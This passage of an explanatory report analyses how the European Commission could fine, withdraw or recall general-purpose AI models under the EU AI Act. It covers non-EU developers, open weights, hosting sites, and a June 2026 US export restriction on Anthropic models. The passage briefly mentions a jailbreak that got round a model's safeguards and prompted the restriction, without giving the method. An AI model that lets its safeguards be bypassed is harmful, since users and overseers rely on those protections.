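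| Small Chinese developer | €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million | 75% |

The small developer could in theory be fined three-quarters of its annual sales. For most other fines under the Act, small companies get the lower of the two limits, but Article 101 has no such rule. The developer's actual fine would probably be far below the maximum, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made to it or under a code of practice.

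"Preceding financial year" presumably means the year before the Commission imposes the fine, so the maximum for a fast-growing company can depend heavily on the date of the decision. Suppose an American developer's turnover was €10 billion in 2025 and €50 billion in 2026. The Commission could fine it at most €300 million in December 2026, but up to €1.5 billion for the same breach a month later.

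OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident shows how a fine might arise. The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Commission also could not yet fine anyone when the incident happened in May, so it would probably have to show that OpenAI was still breaching its duty to report after 2 August.

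### Procedure and time limits

A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, and it can ask to see the file only after receiving them. It then gets every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. The outside advisers who see the full file have one week to ask the Commission to release a further document to the company itself. The Commission will do so only if the company cannot defend itself properly without that document.

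The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Any step in the investigation, including a request for documents or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time when a court is reviewing the Commission's decision.

If a breach ends on 1 March 2027, for example, the Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032. A request for information on 1 February 2032 would give it another five years, until 1 February 2037. Later requests could extend that deadline by only one month, to 1 March 2037.

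### Collecting from a company with no EU assets

Under EU treaty law, the Commission can enforce a fine through the national courts of any member state. A large American developer usually has European offices, bank accounts and customers who owe it money, so it would struggle to avoid paying. A developer in Hangzhou that only publishes weights has none of these. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, and the EU has no agreement with China under which a Chinese court would collect a fine for the Commission. A developer's authorised representative does not have to pay the developer's fine.

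Data-protection authorities have already faced the problem of enforcing EU law against a company with no office in the EU. Between 2022 and 2024, the authorities of France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, more than €90 million in total. Clearview maintained that EU law did not apply to it. In 2023 the French authority added €5.2 million because the company had not shown that it had complied.

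The Commission has five years to collect a fine once the decision is final. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts that period, and there is no overall ten-year limit. If the Hangzhou developer wanted to open an office in Berlin or sell API access to European companies years later, it might have to pay the fine first. This is a real deterrent mainly for companies that want to do business internationally.

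### Recalling a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall aims to get the system back from its users or stop them using it. Both are technically easy for a closed model because the developer can switch off access on its own servers. It could block customers in the EU and keep serving everyone else, though some would evade the block by hiding their location.

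Withdrawal is the only realistic measure for published weights. The developer can delete the files from its own page, block downloads from the EU and ask users to stop using the model. It can't delete the copies on users' machines, and other people may have uploaded the files elsewhere. Permissive licences generally don't let a developer cancel the rights of people who already have a copy.

A withdrawal order could still greatly reduce ordinary use. Large models need expensive hardware, so most European businesses use them through a cloud company. If the main cloud companies dropped a model, most of its European customers would soon have to switch. But the order would not affect an attacker running a saved copy on rented chips.

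Even a fully effective withdrawal would only stop supply in the EU. That would work well against a model that gives European patients dangerous medical advice, but much less well against one that helps criminals attack hospitals, because the criminals could use it from a country where it is still available. For cyberattacks, the Commission would achieve more by getting the developer to improve its safeguards worldwide. A company with business in Europe is more likely to make a binding commitment to do this than a small developer with none.

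### Hosting sites and cloud companies

An Article 93 order binds the provider of the model. A site that hosts the files is usually not the provider, so the Commission could not use Article 93 to make it delete them.

The Commission could ask the site to remove the files voluntarily, or it could rely on the Digital Services Act, under which a hosting service can become liable for illegal content if it learns of the content and doesn't act quickly. In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner used the act to report DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, arguing that it sent users' data to China unlawfully, and left the two companies to decide whether to remove it. It is uncertain whether a withdrawn model's weights would also count as illegal content, since the files themselves contain nothing that is illegal to possess.

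In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its app collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The authority had some influence because DeepSeek relied on Apple and Google, which have large European businesses, to distribute its app. A developer that only uploads model weights relies much less on other companies.

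A cloud company that kept offering the model after its developer had withdrawn it would take a larger risk. The Commission could argue that the cloud company had become the model's provider, by analogy with its rule for companies that build a model into EU products after the developer has excluded the EU. It could then address an order directly to the cloud company. No court has considered this argument, and a cloud company with thousands of other models to sell would have little reason to test it.

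### European companies that use the model

Cornelißen explains that companies that build Claude or GPT into their products through an API get no new duties when the Commission acts against the model's developer. However, they may suddenly lose access to the model. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises software developers to make models switchable through a setting, and project managers to plan for a second supplier or a model on their own servers.

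A company that runs downloaded weights can usually keep using them, because the Commission's order to the model's provider does not bind it. If the company has retrained the model so heavily that it counts as a provider itself, the Commission could send it a separate order. National authorities can also restrict a finished AI system that presents a risk, whatever model it uses.

Some companies may not know that they depend on a withdrawn model. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry businesses are using open-source software without realising that it relies heavily on Chinese AI. A bank might not learn that its customer-service software ran on the Hangzhou model until the supplier announced a replacement.

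### Developers that leave or delay

A developer that objects to an order can take its model off the EU market. This would end most of its future duties for that model, and it would also achieve the Commission's aim if the Commission had wanted the model withdrawn. The company could still face a fine for what it did before leaving.

Companies are more likely to delay releasing a model in the EU than to leave the market completely. After complaining that European regulation was unpredictable, Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024 under a licence that denied companies and individuals based in the EU the versions that could process images. Europeans could still use finished products that contained those versions.

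The Commission also has to deal with powerful models that are not properly on the EU market. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, and the EU got access about two months after the first American ones, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it would use them to get access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. That threat puts pressure on Anthropic as long as it sells other models in Europe, but the Commission would have a weak legal basis for demanding to evaluate Mythos if the company had never placed it on the EU market.

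Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe was "better off" without Anthropic's two most advanced models because of their cybersecurity risks. AI Frontiers argues the opposite, because companies and governments need such models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. This argument is stronger than Salla's if criminals elsewhere can already use a model, but weaker while access is limited to a few organisations that have agreed to use it for defence.

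### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in shared cloud systems.

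Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the government probably relied on a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often used this power for chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

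The department ended the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to government priorities. The Commission might seek something similar as a binding commitment under Article 93, but only through a formal decision that a court could review.

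The EU had little influence on this. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off, and Brussels had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access on its own. The British government asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web.

A similar order today would hinder the Commission's ability to gather evidence more than its power to remove a model. If the Commission wanted Fable 5 withdrawn and the United States had banned its export, Anthropic could satisfy both by switching it off in Europe. But if the Commission demanded access for an evaluation, nearly all its evaluators would be foreign nationals under American law, and Anthropic could not give them access without a licence. The Commission could fine the company for refusing, because the refusal would be intentional. A fine would not produce the test results,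 though, and the Commission would have to consider whether it was fair to punish a company for obeying its own government.

### Chinese secrecy and export law

A Chinese developer might face the same difficulty over documents. The Data Security Law bans giving data stored in China to foreign authorities without permission, and Chinese rules also require a government security assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad. State-secrets law could cover a developer's work for government customers. China also restricts exports of certain AI technologies. It added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list in 2020, during negotiations over a sale of TikTok's American business.

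These laws matter more for training records, source code and the weights of closed models such as ByteDance's Doubao than for published weights, which are already outside the country. The Commission might be able to establish what a Chinese open model can do without learning how the company trained it or what the company's own tests showed. It could fine the company for not providing that information, but collecting the fine would depend on the company having assets in Europe.

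### Trade threats

The US government has also threatened to retaliate over European digital rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. That December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. Those threats were not about Article 93 orders, but a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could easily provoke another threat.

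A trade threat doesn't change the Commission's legal powers, but it may affect how the Commission uses them, because the Commission decides which cases to open, how fast to move and how large a fine to propose. According to a New York Times investigation cited by Uuk, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. If the Commission hesitated over American companies and acted quickly against Chinese ones, a Chinese developer could reasonably complain of unequal treatment.

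### How the Commission answers

The Commission's main leverage is that companies want to sell in the EU, a market of about 450 million people. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament in May that Anthropic would come under the Office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU, according to IAPP. The Commission has good leverage over large American developers but little over a developer that earns nothing in Europe. AI Frontiers adds that the American developers could also come to depend on European data centres and staff if Europe built enough computing capacity.

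The Commission has also become more willing to mention its strongest powers in public. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports. He added that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper". His description of these powers under Article 93 is accurate for closed models, but the Commission cannot carry out a recall of weights that have already been downloaded, even though it can order one.

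In response to the American restrictions in June, Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen called for swift adoption of measures to reduce the EU's dependence on American and Asian technology (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). European alternatives would make the EU less vulnerable to being cut off, but they would not help the Commission enforce an order in California or Hangzhou.

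International cooperation might help with unpaid fines and missing records. Uuk reported in October that the Commission backs a proposed international body to monitor AI safety. After the US midterm elections in November, von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time, according to Uuk. A monitoring body could warn several governments about the same model at once. But it would help with the fines and records only if the United States and China agreed to act on its findings, and neither has.

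### Critics on both sides

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, accused the Commission this autumn of failing to keep pace with AI. He considers its working methods unsuited to the subject and its enforcement of the Act inadequate. The civil-society groups and researchers who wrote to EU leaders in November want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The AI Office's small staff may partly explain the problems these critics see.

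Other critics think the EU is doing too much. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay important parts of the Act for two years, warning that unclear and overlapping rules were harming Europe's competitiveness. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice for similar reasons. The American government opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation. Virkkunen replies that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs.

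The two groups are partly talking about different things. Companies pay for lawyers, documentation and tests whether or not the Commission acts, and a small developer may find those costs excessive. Voss and the November letter address what happens after a serious incident, and the record supports them on that point. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, the Commission could act from 2 August, and four months later it was still assessing the companies' written answers. Whether this is too slow depends partly on how hard the legal questions are, since a court could annul a rushed order. But the American government shut down two models in an evening because of one reported jailbreak, and European officials have yet to show that their more careful procedure can stop a dangerous model in time.
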